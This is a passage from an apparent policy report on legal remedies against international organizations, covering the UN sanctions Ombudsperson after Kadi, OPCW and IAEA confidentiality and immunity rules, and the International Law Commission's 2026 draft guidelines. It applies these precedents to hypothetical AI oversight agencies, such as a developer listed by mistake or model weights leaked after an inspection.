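The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reversed that ruling on 3 September 2008. It said that it was reviewing an EU law, not the Security Council's decision, and that every EU law must respect fundamental rights, even one that copies a UN list. The judges accepted that a freeze must come without warning, so that the person cannot move the money first. But the EU had not told Kadi the reasons afterwards either, so he could not answer them and no court could check them. The Court annulled the regulation as far as it applied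 to him, but left the freeze in place for three months to give the EU time to correct its procedure.

The EU then sent Kadi a short UN summary of the allegations, considered his reply and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in the lower court in September 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013.

The Security Council relied on national governments to freeze the money, but after these judgments the EU could no longer lawfully do so without giving reasons that would stand up in court. In December 2009 the Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson by Resolution 1904. Charity & Security Network describes the office as a response to complaints about due process.

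At first, the Ombudsperson could collect information and set out the arguments but could not recommend a decision, and a single committee member could still keep someone on the list. In its 2010 judgment for Kadi, the lower EU court said that the new office was no substitute for judicial review. Nine months later, in Resolution 1989, the Council allowed the Ombudsperson to recommend removal and made those recommendations take effect automatically unless the committee or the Council decided otherwise. The timing suggests that the court cases influenced this change, although several European governments had also been pressing for reform. Kadi came off the list through the Ombudsperson in October 2012, before his last court case had ended.

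### A delisting request, step by step

Malanjum gives the dates for Yassine Chekkouri, whom the committee removed in 2024.

1. The petitioner writes to the Ombudsperson, who checks the request and passes it to the committee. Someone who has applied before must provide new information. Chekkouri's request reached the committee on 23 June 2023.
2. The Ombudsperson asks governments for evidence, starting with the one that proposed the name. This takes four months, with a possible extension of two. In Chekkouri's case it ended on 23 December.
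3. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, if possible at an interview in person, and then writes a report with a recommendation. This takes two to four months. The committee received the report on Chekkouri on 23 April 2024.
4. The Ombudsperson presents the report to the committee and answers questions. This happened on 21 June.
5. If the Ombudsperson has recommended keeping the name, it stays on the list. If the recommendation is to remove it, the name comes off after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep it or a member asks for the Security Council to decide. Chekkouri came off the list on 23 August.
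6. The petitioner receives the decision and, since a reform in 2024, the report itself with sensitive passages blacked out. Chekkouri received his on 6 September, more than fourteen months after his request reached the committee.

The fifth step reverses the old voting rule, under which one government could keep a person on the list by objecting to removal. Now one government can get the person off by refusing to join the other fourteen in keeping the name. The United Nations describes both exceptions in its guidance for petitioners. In the May 2024 version of its page about the office, it stated that the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

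The larger loophole is that a government can send the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto removal from the list. The sanctions stay in force until the Council decides. Sending a case there would mean opposing the Ombudsperson's findings openly and at a high level, which is probably why governments have avoided it.

The committee's dates also show that members tend to let the full 60 days pass. Lionel Dumont came off the list in February 2025, exactly 60 days after the Ombudsperson presented his case. By contrast, the three most recent refusals up to March 2025 each came on the day the case was presented.

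The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the petitioner on the list today. This standard is much lower than a criminal court's, and the Ombudsperson need not follow a national court's findings for or against the petitioner. The review does not cover whether the committee was right to list the petitioner originally. Malanjum writes that he does not rule on that decision even when a case shows no adequate evidence that the petitioner was ever linked to al-Qaida or Islamic State.

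### How often requests succeed

By late March 2025, the sanctions list ombudsperson's office had accepted 112 requests, of which 105 had completed the process. Malanjum (2025), in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025*, reports that 72 of these (69 per cent) succeeded and 33 failed. At least one more person or group came off the list that June, according to Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025).

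The overall rate hides a decline. The table compares Malanjum's totals with earlier ones from United Nations (2018) and United Nations (2021).

| Period | Requests decided | Granted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to August 2018 | 74 | 57 | 77% |
| August 2018 to February 2021 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| February 2021 to March 2025 | 21 | 10 | 48% |

Perhaps the people with the strongest cases applied first, and some recent petitioners had already failed once. There have also been so few cases since 2018 that a handful could change the rate noticeably. Still, a new petitioner should expect roughly even odds rather than the 69 per cent in the official totals.

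Far fewer people apply than could. Malanjum thinks that many people on the list don't know about the office, and that their governments may not know either. Only eight of the 112 requests had a company or other organization as a petitioner. In 64 cases the petitioner had a lawyer.

### Independence and reach

The Ombudsperson may not take instructions from any government, but the office is inside the UN Secretariat and depends on it for staff and money. The Ombudsperson works on a consultant's contract, which became less secure in 2024 and 2025 because the UN was short of cash. In one case the Secretariat had no money for travel, so the Ombudsperson, Malanjum, had to cancel interviews with the petitioner and a character witness. The committee allowed two extra months, and he made the trip after the money arrived. Slow translation delayed other cases.

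No deputy fills in when the post of Ombudsperson is vacant. The second Ombudsperson left in 2017, and the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 May 2018 from the Secretary-General* (2018) announced the appointment of the third. In March 2025 Malanjum gave notice that he would leave on 1 October. He said the long notice should give the Secretariat time to avoid another gap, but it is unclear whether a successor took over on time. The office's current mandate runs until 17 June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024), and the Security Council would have to renew it for the office to continue.

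Governments also control much of the evidence. By 2025 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, but it could not compel governments to share it. In the two cases it completed between March and September 2024, seven governments did not reply to its requests. Malanjum warned governments not to "influence or coax" the Ombudsperson towards a result. A record of never being overturned would mean less if the Ombudsperson recommended removal only when the powerful members were likely to accept it. Outsiders cannot check whether this happens because the reports remain confidential.

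The sanctions ombudsperson's office covers only the list for Islamic State and al-Qaida. People on the Security Council's other lists, such as those for North Korea or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, still have to use the focal point. The Council strengthened the focal point in 2024, but the focal point's findings do not take effect by default. Governments can also remove anyone for political reasons. In November 2025 the Security Council itself took Syria's president and interior minister off the Islamic State and al-Qaida list (Sanctions Monitoring Board, *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*, 2025), and neither had to show that the original evidence was weak.

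### Why one office changed outcomes

Outside courts had leverage over the sanctions list because the Security Council needs national governments to enforce it. An EU court in Luxembourg could not change the list, but it could stop 27 countries from applying it to Kadi. In Kosovo, UNMIK made and enforced its own laws, so the camp residents had no other government's decision to challenge. Local courts could not hear a case against UNMIK, and the European Court of Human Rights had already declined to review UNMIK's conduct in *Behrami*. Ignoring the Panel therefore brought UNMIK only some bad publicity.

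Court pressure explains why the Security Council created the Ombudsperson and then strengthened the office. It explains individual decisions less well, because many successful petitioners presumably had no case in a European court and no prospect of one. In those cases, the default rule probably mattered more. A government that is unsure or busy lets the 60 days pass, and the petitioner's name comes off the sanctions list. In Kosovo, by contrast, complainants received nothing when UNMIK did not act on a Panel opinion.

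The two offices also asked for different remedies. The sanctions ombudsperson asked for names to be taken off a list, which costs the UN almost nothing and is put into practice by banks and border guards around the world. The Kosovo Panel asked for money and an admission of fault. If the Panel's opinions had taken effect automatically after 60 days, UNMIK would have owed the Mitrovica families compensation, but immunity from execution would have stopped them from collecting it. Someone would also still have had to find them safe housing. A rule that opinions take effect by default works best where the remedy is to cancel a decision.

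INTERPOL's experience suggests that reform does not always require a defeat in court. INTERPOL circulates "red notices", which alert police forces that a member country wants someone arrested. In 2013 Beneyto criticized the commission that reviews these notices because it gave no reasons for its decisions and could not bind INTERPOL. Under rules in force since 2017, the commission gives reasons and its decisions are binding. INTERPOL changed the rules after years of criticism from campaigners and European politicians, without a defeat comparable to *Kadi*. But it also had a practical reason to make its notices more reliable, because police forces can ignore red notices they distrust, and some did.

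These are only a few cases, and the Security Council adopted the default rule while the courts were still putting pressure on the Council, so nobody can measure the effects of the courts and the rule separately. Most likely, the courts gave governments a reason to accept the rule, which then helped people who never went to court.

### The listed developer

Suppose an AI agency lists a developer after confusing it with another company of a similar name, and chip suppliers and cloud providers stop dealing with the developer the next day. If the agency had an ombudsperson like the Security Council's, the developer would have a good chance of getting off the list, since no government would have real evidence against it. The process might also be quicker than Chekkouri's, because the Security Council's Ombudsperson can shorten the collection of evidence if the government that proposed the listing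 does not oppose removal.

A small developer that cannot rent computing power might still run out of money well before the Ombudsperson's review ends. Even without the six months that governments took to send in evidence, Chekkouri's case would have lasted more than eight months, and the procedure does not lift the sanctions while the Ombudsperson investigates.

The agency would have less reason than the Security Council to act without warning. A person who learns of a coming asset freeze can move money overnight. If the agency warned a developer of a chip ban, the developer might rush to place orders, but the agency could ask suppliers to hold deliveries for a week while it heard the developer's side. Acting without notice would be easier to justify if the agency feared that the developer would copy a dangerous model and hide it.

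Whether the developer could rely on *Kadi* would depend on how the restrictions reached its suppliers. If the EU turned the agency's list into a regulation, the developer could demand the reasons for its entry and ask the EU's courts to annul it. If chip makers checked the list and cancelled orders to be safe, there might be no law for a court to annul. The developer might have a contract claim against a supplier, unless the contract allowed cancellation in such cases, as many would. The agency would be even harder to challenge if it enforced its list through locks built into the chips, because no government or supplier would have to act.

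Under a procedure like the Security Council's, the developer would receive no damages for lost customers after being removed from the list. It would also have no finding that the agency had made a mistake, because the Ombudsperson does not rule on the original listing. A body like the Kosovo Panel could make that finding and recommend compensation, but the agency could refuse to pay. The developer would also want to show its customers why it had been removed, but the Ombudsperson's reports are confidential. Malanjum has suggested publishing edited versions in successful cases, though he recognizes that governments might then share less evidence.

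## Chemical weapons and nuclear inspections: who answers when secrets leak

If an inspected AI developer's model weights appear online, the developer may never find out how they got there. International inspectors have been entering private factories for decades, and the governments that sent them worried about leaks from the start, so there are written rules about them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the Chemical Weapons Convention, has the most detailed rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a shorter set for nuclear sites. Both inspectorates must protect a company's secrets, but neither has a standing procedure through which the company itself can claim compensation for a leak.

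### What inspectors may see at a private plant

Many chemicals that can go into weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make mustard gas and some inks and dyes. Governments therefore declare to the OPCW which private plants handle significant quantities of such chemicals, and its inspectors visit more than 200 industrial sites in most years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex allows inspectors at a plant that makes thiodiglycol to look at storage areas, feed pipes, control equipment, waste handling and the outside of the reaction vessels. They may read relevant records, and they may interview staff with a government representative present. They have four days, unless both sides agree on more. Plant staff or officials usually take the photographs and samples at the inspectors' request, and the government may keep part of every sample.

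A second annex, the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, limits what the inspectors can take away. They may ask only for information they need, and may not record anything unrelated that they learn by accident. The government may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. Plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant. Staff must keep secrets even after they leave the OPCW, and they sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it.

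Some information will leave the plant anyway. The confidentiality policy that OPCW (2017) adopted counts samples as information, and even clothes and personal belongings as possible sources of it.

These protections belong mainly to the state, although the secrets are the company's. Information is confidential if the government designates it as confidential, or if the OPCW's director-general judges that disclosure could damage the state or the working of the Convention. Under the policy, the director-general must also consider harm to commercial firms. Still, a company that wants to be sure a process is protected needs its government to ask for that protection.

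### The inspectors' immunities

During an inspection, OPCW inspectors have most of the immunities of a diplomat. Police may not arrest them or search their rooms. Their papers, correspondence, samples and approved equipment are inviolable, so a judge could not order an inspector to hand over a notebook. The host country's criminal courts cannot try them, and its civil courts can hear claims against them only in a few cases, such as a dispute over a house they own privately.

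Inspectors have less protection once they leave the country, because the Verification Annex then preserves their immunity only for official acts. Selling a company's formula to a competitor is hard to describe as an official act, so a court might be able to try an inspector for it without the OPCW's permission. But OPCW policy assumes that former staff may still have immunity for what they did while in service, and a cautious judge would probably wait for the director-general's view.

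### The inquiry after a suspected breach

The OPCW's director-general must investigate whenever a member state alleges a breach of confidentiality. Even if no state has complained, the director-general must investigate if there is a sufficient indication that someone has broken the rules. A company can send the OPCW its evidence, but the director-general judges whether that evidence is sufficient to require an investigation.

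Under the policy, the director-general first decides whether the evidence, if true, could show a breach. Investigators then collect documents, interview staff and assess the damage. They may consult the company's representatives if a government nominates them. An inquiry that takes longer than three months requires an interim report. The full final report goes to the people directly involved and to the state that complained, and other members may ask for a version without the confidential details. The policy does not mention giving the company a copy, so it may have to ask its government for one.

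The OPCW's director-general must discipline staff who broke the rules. Former staff can lose financial entitlements or be barred from working there again. The director-general may also waive an official's immunity from prosecution, but only if the breach was serious, the official was personally responsible and damage resulted. The official can appeal the waiver. If the waiver stands, a state with jurisdiction should bring proceedings, though each state decides whether its law applies.

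The OPCW used this procedure after an engineering assessment by one of its inspectors appeared on a website in May 2019. The assessment concerned two gas cylinders found at Douma, the site of a chemical attack in Syria. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), the director-general opened the inquiry that July. Melono (2020) told member states the following February, in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing*, that the deputy director-general had led the inquiry with help from two outside investigators. The inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had violated their duty of secrecy. The leak exposed a dispute over the OPCW's own findings rather than business secrets, so nobody had to decide who should compensate a company for their loss.

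### The clause on the organization's own liability

Paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex provides that the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for any breach of confidentiality by members of its secretariat. This goes further than immunity, which an organization can waive to let a court decide whether it owes money. Under paragraph 22 the OPCW owes nothing, so a waiver would not help a company whose secrets leaked. The clause makes no exception for deliberate leaks or for very large losses.

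Paragraph 22 covers only breaches by the secretariat, so it does not protect a member government that leaks what the OPCW sent it. A theft by hackers would be harder to classify. The OPCW could call it a crime by outsiders, while the company whose secrets were stolen would blame the staff who had left the server badly protected. If the company won that argument, the theft would count as a breach by the secretariat, and paragraph 22 would shield the OPCW from liability.

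The confidentiality policy leaves compensation to the member states. It does not require them to provide any.

### The confidentiality commission

The annex provides for a Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality to handle breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. Its twenty members, four from each of five regions, serve in a personal capacity and may not hold any other OPCW office.

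A company cannot bring a case to the Confidentiality Commission itself. Under Rule 12 of OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2013), only the director-general or a member state can start proceedings over a breach of confidentiality. OPCW's *Amendments to the Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (2022) updated cross-references in other rules but did not change this one. Two states may also choose the commission to settle a dispute between them, and the Conference, where all members sit, may refer other disputes to it. The commission may let a company make submissions if it thinks the company has a "substantial interest" in a case. The company would still depend on its government to file the case and to decide whether to accept a settlement.

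To establish the facts, the commission can require the parties to produce documents. This includes the OPCW itself, whose archives a national court could not access. The commission can also appoint experts and tell the director-general to investigate further. The OPCW procedures set short deadlines, such as thirty days to reply to a claim. If mediation fails and the commission holds a hearing, its final report must state whether there was a breach, who was responsible and how much damage it caused.

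The report can recommend a remedy but is not binding. For a binding decision, both sides must agree to arbitration. The policy mentions arbitration only for disputes between two states, but the operating procedures also refer to arbitration rules for disputes between states and international organizations. Even if the OPCW agreed to arbitrate, it would cite paragraph 22. A government could therefore prove that OPCW staff had leaked a secret worth €50 million and still have no right to collect anything from the organization.

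The commission has apparently never decided a case. OPCW (2016) stated that nobody had called on it since its creation in 1997, and there is no public sign that anyone has since. Melono's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) says that its members practised on a mock dispute in May 2024. OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) notes the commission's latest annual report and three new members but mentions no dispute.

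One plausible explanation for this record is that the OPCW has kept companies' secrets well, since its inspectors remove little and rarely need to know exactly how a plant makes its products. Another is that some companies suspected a leak but saw no point in persuading a government to seek a report that could not require payment. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation matters more without knowing how many leaks occurred.

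### The nuclear agreements

The IAEA's immunities come from an agreement that its board approved in 1959. The agreement follows the UN pattern, including the duty to provide a way to settle private disputes. Inspectors on mission have immunity from arrest, and their papers are inviolable. Because the agreement binds only the members that accept it, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s also requires each inspected state to grant the immunities that inspectors need for their work.

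The model agreement requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It also lets a state ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, rather than send it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

One of the two clauses on damage covers nuclear incidents, such as an accident at a reactor during an inspection. It requires the state to give the IAEA and its staff the same protection against third-party liability, including insurance, that its own nationals have. In many countries the law makes the plant's operator pay for nuclear damage, whoever caused the accident, and requires the operator to carry insurance. Neighbors harmed by an accident could then sue an operator able to pay, even though they could not sue the IAEA.

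The other clause covers all remaining damage that results from safeguards. The state and the IAEA must settle claims against each other "in accordance with international law", and can generally take unresolved disputes to binding arbitration. A leaked industrial secret would seem to fall under this clause. The inspected state has a better claim against the IAEA than it would have against the OPCW, because no provision like paragraph 22 rules out liability in advance. It would still have to prove that the IAEA had broken an obligation, and the agency would argue that it had promised only to take precautions, not to guarantee secrecy. The company is not a party to the safeguards agreement, so it would again have to rely on its government.

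### Diplomatic protection

In diplomatic protection, a state takes up a claim for one of its citizens or companies and treats the injury as an injury to itself. It may negotiate, ask for arbitration or go to an international court if one has jurisdiction. Belgium took up its citizens' claims after the UN's operation in the Congo.

Under international law, a state has the right, but no duty, to bring a claim on behalf of its citizens or companies. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, Spanish authorities had declared a power company bankrupt. The company was incorporated in Canada, but most of its shareholders were apparently Belgian. Canada intervened for the company at first but later stopped, and Belgium then sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim because the right to protect the company belonged to Canada. It added that a state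 may base its decision whether to act on political considerations unrelated to the case.

An AI developer could be in the same position. If it is incorporated in one country but its investors and engineers are in another, the government that cares most about the leak may have no right to bring the claim.

The government entitled to bring a claim may also have reasons to stay silent. It helped create the inspectorate and may not want to discredit it in its first years. It may fear that a complaint would lead to closer inspections of its own military laboratories. It may also have received a copy of the weights from the agency and let them leak itself. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, for example, the technical body would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments. If one of those governments caused the leak, a developer in that country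 would have to ask the same government to present its claim.

The International Law Commission has recommended that states consult injured nationals and pass on any compensation they obtain, but a developer could not use these recommendations to force its government to act.

### Suing one's own government in the United States

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 also lets American chemical companies sue the United States for damages if OPCW inspectors wrongfully injure them or take their property. Before suing over a taking, a company must give the government a year's notice, during which officials are to seek whatever diplomatic remedies they consider appropriate. If these fail, the company can sue without further diplomatic help.

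The statute also makes these claims easier to prove. The company must first present enough evidence to suggest that inspectors revealed or took its secrets without authority. The government then has to disprove the claim. Judges may consider evidence such as the appearance of similar technology elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. That would help a company that had lost a secret but could not see the inspectors' files.

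Taxpayers bear the cost instead of the OPCW, which is defensible because the government agreed to the inspections on the company's behalf. The Act covers only chemical weapons inspections. Congress would have to pass a similar law for an AI inspectorate, and developers in other countries would need their own legislatures to do the same.

### The inspected developer

Suppose an AI agency has adopted the OPCW's rules, and a developer's model weights appear online three weeks after an inspection. The developer's legal position would depend on who leaked them.

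| Source of the leak | Whom the developer could pursue | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector sold a copy | The inspector | The court may wait for a waiver, and the inspector could not pay for the loss |
| Agency staff left a server unprotected | Possibly its own government | The agency is not liable, and few states are likely to have a law like the American one |
| A government that received a copy lost it | That government | If it is a foreign government, the developer will probably need its own state to act |
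| A company that hosted the agency's copy was careless | The hosting company | The developer has no contract with it, and the agency holds much of the evidence |
| An employee of the developer copied the weights | The employee or an insurer | The employee could not pay, and insurance may not cover the loss |

The developer has to know which row of the table fits its case before it can choose a defendant. The agency's access logs are inviolable, so the developer should keep its own record of every file the inspectors opened or copied. It could also mark the agency's copy of the model with tiny changes to the weights that do not affect how the model works. If the leaked copy had the same changes, the leak probably came from the agency or from someone the agency had sent the file to. A thief might remove the marks by training the model a little further. The agency would also need to know about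 the changes so that it could verify that it had received the real model.

Leaked model weights could cause a larger loss than a stolen chemical process, which weakens the comparison with chemical plants. A rival that steals a chemical process still needs a factory, materials and trained staff, and a court may order it to stop production. Anyone who downloads leaked weights and has enough computing power can run the model the same day. Courts can order websites to remove the file, but they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A developer that spent $500 million on training could lose most of the model's commercial value in a week. The OPCW's apparently good record therefore offers only limited reassurance, because its inspectors seldom take away a company's most valuable asset, whereas an AI agency that copied the weights would have taken it.

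Adopting the IAEA's practice of reading sensitive designs on site would considerably reduce the risk of leaks. Inspectors could test the model on the developer's machines and leave the weights there. But they would have to trust equipment that the developer controlled, and a dishonest developer might show them a different model from the one it was using.

### Why inspectorates need some immunity

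States under inspection sometimes try to obstruct inspectors. In September 1991 an international team in Baghdad found documents about Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Iraqi officials demanded the papers, the inspectors refused, and a four-day standoff in a car park followed. In 2019 Iran briefly prevented an IAEA inspector from leaving the country, saying she had set off an explosives alarm at the Natanz enrichment plant.

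A government that wanted to obstruct inspectors could do so more respectably through its courts. A developer with close ties to the government could accuse inspectors of stealing trade secrets on the morning they arrived, and a local judge could order them to surrender their laptops until the case was over. Even a two-day delay might be enough for the developer to delete a forbidden model or move it abroad. The agency could appeal later, but the evidence would be gone. This is a strong argument for protecting inspectors, their papers and their equipment from national courts, even when an honest developer sues, since nobody can tell in advance which lawsuits are sincere.

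The argument does not extend easily to paragraph 22. If an international panel heard claims for money after the inspection, those claims would not keep anyone out of a data centre or involve local judges. Paragraph 22 protects the agency's budget. That is a legitimate concern, because an agency that spent $100 million a year could not pay a developer $500 million without asking its members for more. Inspectors who feared such a bill might also refuse to copy files they needed and miss a violation. But a limit on damages would address both problems, while excluding liability completely leaves the developer to bear the entire cost of an inspection meant to benefit everyone.

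## The International Law Commission's 2026 guidelines on claims by private parties

A company whose secrets leak from the chemical weapons inspectorate cannot bring its own case, because that organization's rules give the right to states. On 29 May 2026 the International Law Commission, which drafted the articles on the responsibility of international organizations, adopted on first reading twelve draft guidelines meant for all such organizations. Guidelines 8 to 12 deal with claims by private parties. They call on organizations to provide a way to settle these claims and on states to respect organizations' immunity, but neither request depends on the other.

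### How the Commission works

The Commission is a UN General Assembly body of 34 international lawyers. Its drafts have led to major treaties, including the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026), which also reported the guidelines' adoption.

For each topic, a special rapporteur studies the practice and proposes a text. The members debate it, and a drafting committee settles the wording. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*, by Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, explains that the Commission tries to decide by consensus because a text carries more weight when it expresses the view of the whole body. Consensus also tends to produce compromise wording, which is common in these guidelines.

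Wood suggested the topic in 2016 in *The settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties*. The International Law Commission (2024) took it up in 2022 and appointed August Reinisch, a law professor in Vienna, as special rapporteur. In 2023 it dropped the word "international" before "disputes" in the topic's title so that the guidelines could cover private claims, which are far more common than disputes with states.

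The guidelines will not be binding because they will not be a treaty. In April 2024 Rolf Einar Fife, a Norwegian member, said they were meant to direct users to answers that follow existing rules or seem most appropriate today, according to International Law Commission records. The text therefore combines restatements of law with advice. Judges may still rely on it. Dutch courts used the Commission's articles on responsibility in the Srebrenica cases, although states have never turned those articles into a treaty.

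### What the verbs mean

In legal drafting, "shall" normally marks a duty and "should" a recommendation. In *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, Fife (2026), the chair of the drafting committee, explained to the other members why the committee had chosen each verb.

| Guideline | Addressed mainly to | Key words | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Choice of means | Organizations and private parties | "should" | Recommends suitable means, with regard for unequal parties |
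| 9. Immunity | States | "is to be respected" | A compromise between "should" and "shall" |
| 10. Immunity and dispute settlement | Organizations | "endeavour", then "shall" | Organizations try to settle disputes and provide ways of doing so |
| 11. Access to justice | Mainly organizations | "shall be effective" | Sets a minimum standard for the alternatives to national courts |
| 12. Fair procedure | Courts, arbitrators and tribunals | "shall" | Requires independence, impartiality and due process |

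Lawyers distinguish duties of conduct from duties of result. A doctor normally owes a patient competent treatment, which is a duty of conduct, while a courier who promises delivery by noon owes a result. The drafting committee rejected the words "shall settle" in guideline 10 because it did not want to make organizations guarantee a settlement. That is reasonable, since a claimant may refuse every offer.

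But Fife also describes the duty to provide appropriate modes of settlement as one of conduct. That label fits less well, because an agency either has a claims office or doesn't. Under a duty of conduct, an agency whose members had argued for five years over the budget for an arbitration panel could say that it had tried to set one up. The standards in guidelines 11 and 12 look more like duties of result, since a biased judge or an arbitrary ruling would be a breach however hard the agency had tried to avoid it.

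Guidelines 8 to 12 apply to any "private party". The Commission took the term's definition from its earlier articles, which refer to any person or entity other than a state or an international organization. All six claimants would qualify.

### Unequal parties

Guideline 8 recommends that organizations and private parties settle disputes in good faith, in a spirit of cooperation and by whatever means suit the circumstances. Negotiation, mediation and arbitration all qualify, and the guideline doesn't rank the means.

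Reinisch had proposed the wording the Commission already used for disputes between organizations and states. In *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report*, Oyarzábal (2026), an Argentine member of the Commission, objected that free choice is meaningful only between equals and otherwise favors the stronger party. He pointed out that an organization can sue a supplier in a national court, but its immunity stops the supplier from suing back. Arbitration costs too much for most employment disputes and small commercial ones. Mediators often work for an office that the organization created, and organizations sometimes appoint the members of their own claims boards.

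Oyarzábal would have dropped guideline 8. The drafting committee kept it but added a call to consider "the respective positions of the parties and possible disparity between them". The committee took the word "disparity" from a 2012 declaration by Judge Greenwood of the International Court of Justice, in a case where an organization could ask the Court to review a staff tribunal's judgment but the employee could not.

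The new phrase meets only part of Oyarzábal's objection. It might encourage an agency to translate its forms for the villagers or pay for their lawyer, but it doesn't require either, and the agency would still choose which procedures to create. The phrase also covers cases where the private party is stronger, as a large AI developer might be in a dispute with a new agency with forty staff.

### Immunity without conditions

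Guideline 9 asks states to respect organizations' immunity so that the organizations can perform their functions independently and effectively. Reinisch's draft mentioned only "jurisdictional" immunity. The drafting committee removed that word so that the guideline would also cover immunity from execution, which can prevent a claimant from collecting on an unpaid judgment.

Reinisch had written that immunity "should be respected". Oyarzábal and several others objected that this made a binding treaty duty sound optional, while other members replied that guidelines are only recommendations. The compromise was "is to be respected", which Fife calls more normative than "should".

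Some still worried that judges might read the reference to independent functioning as a limit on immunity. Fife promised that the commentary, which explains each guideline, would warn against an overly narrow reading.

The Commission did not make immunity depend on whether the claimant has another remedy. Reinisch accepted that organizations come under pressure to create remedies when courts refuse them immunity, but he thought it better to preserve immunity and demand remedies separately. He also suggested that an organization should consider how far a court case would interfere with its work before invoking immunity, but this did not become a guideline.

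Oyarzábal, too, wanted states to respect the immunities they had already granted, but for future treaties he proposed a guideline recommending that immunity be conditional on appropriate means of settlement. He cited Austrian and Swiss legislation as good examples. He argued that this condition would also protect organizations, because courts would have less reason to set immunity aside. The adopted guidelines do not include his proposal. An AI agency's headquarters agreement would be the kind of future treaty it addressed.

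Guideline 9 also leaves open whether an organization has any immunity in states that have not joined it. Fife said that the commentary would discuss the status of immunity under customary law, "if any".

### The duty to provide a way to settle claims

Guideline 10 was not in Reinisch's original proposal but emerged when members wanted something to balance guideline 9. It is probably the most useful of the five to claimants. Under its first sentence, organizations should try to settle their disputes with private parties, so that immunity does not prevent every form of settlement. The second sentence provides that they "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of settlement, and the third concerns access to justice.

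The second sentence follows Section 29 of the General Convention, on which the Haitian cholera victims relied, but drops the restriction to contracts and other private-law disputes. The drafting committee found a precedent for this wider scope in the International Civil Aviation Organization's 1990 agreement with Canada, which covers contracts "or other disputes to which the Organization is a party".

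An agency that followed guideline 10 could not reject the patients' claims by calling the release of a medical model a policy decision. The listed developer would gain even more from the guideline, since a rule limited to private-law claims probably wouldn't cover its case.

Many organizations' treaties still contain the older limit, and for these Reinisch suggested a test based on what the claimant wants. A claim that would stop an organization from doing its main work is not a private-law claim, but a claim for compensation may be one, even if the harm came from that work. Under this test, the patients could seek damages for a faulty model but could not demand that the agency withdraw it. The Haitians' claim for compensation would probably have qualified too.

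Guideline 10 is worded more strongly than a similar proposal from Oyarzábal. He thought international law might not yet oblige an organization to provide for settlement unless a treaty did, so he used "should" for organizations without such a treaty. The drafting committee used "shall" for organizations in general, because the treaty clauses it borrowed from are binding. An organization with no such clause will presumably reply, correctly, that a guideline cannot create a duty. The wording may have more influence on future treaties.

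### M.L.D. v. Philippines

The minimum standard in guideline 11 comes from a complaint made to the UN Human Rights Committee in July 2018. The complainant, an Australian known only as M.L.D., had been employed by the Asian Development Bank in Manila until her contract ended. She alleged violations of her rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, including her rights to a fair hearing and to privacy.

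The Bank has an administrative tribunal for staff. M.L.D. asked for interim measures that would have delayed its decision until her complaints received a fair ruling (UN Human Rights Committee, 2024). The dispute was therefore at least partly about whether her existing remedy was adequate.

Her complaint was against the Philippines because the Bank is not a party to the Covenant. The UN Human Rights Committee adopted its views on 18 July 2024. It accepted that organizations have immunity, but said that a host state may still have jurisdiction under the Covenant if the organization provides no reasonable alternative means of settling disputes. According to Fife, the Committee considered organizations responsible for providing such means to their staff. The Commission also drew on the Committee's views for the rule that the means of settlement "shall not amount to arbitrariness or denial of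 justice".

The idea of reasonable alternative means came from the European Court of Human Rights in *Waite and Kennedy*. M.L.D.'s case extended it well beyond Europe, since more than 170 states are parties to the Covenant. But the Human Rights Committee's views do not bind states as a court judgment would, and the Committee can hear individuals' complaints only against states that have accepted its procedure for them. An evaluator dismissed by an AI agency could therefore complain against the host state if the agency were in Vienna or Seoul, but not if it were in Washington or Shanghai.

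The Commission also applied the standard more widely than the case required. M.L.D. was an employee, but guideline 11 also covers villagers and customers. The standard is low, so a tribunal that weighed the evaluator's evidence badly would probably still meet it, but one that refused to look at the disputed test result might not.

### Whether an ombudsperson is enough

Guideline 11 calls for wider access to "judicial settlement or reasonable alternative means of dispute settlement". Negotiation or mediation will sometimes be enough. Fife said that if they fail, access to justice may require a third party and a procedure that eventually leads to an effective outcome. The text mentions arbitration and administrative tribunals only as examples, and an organization need not offer a particular procedure for each kind of claim. Fife said the wording was broad enough to include an ombudsperson.

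This flexibility has some merit, because a villager may get further with an ombudsperson than with expensive arbitration, but it could also let an agency do very little. Reinisch wanted any substitute for courts or arbitration to protect fair-trial rights at least as well as they do. He noted criticism that the Security Council's Ombudsperson for the sanctions list does not provide an effective remedy, because the office can only recommend removing names. Still, he thought the practice of following those recommendations "points in the right direction" and favored similar offices for the Council's other sanctions lists.

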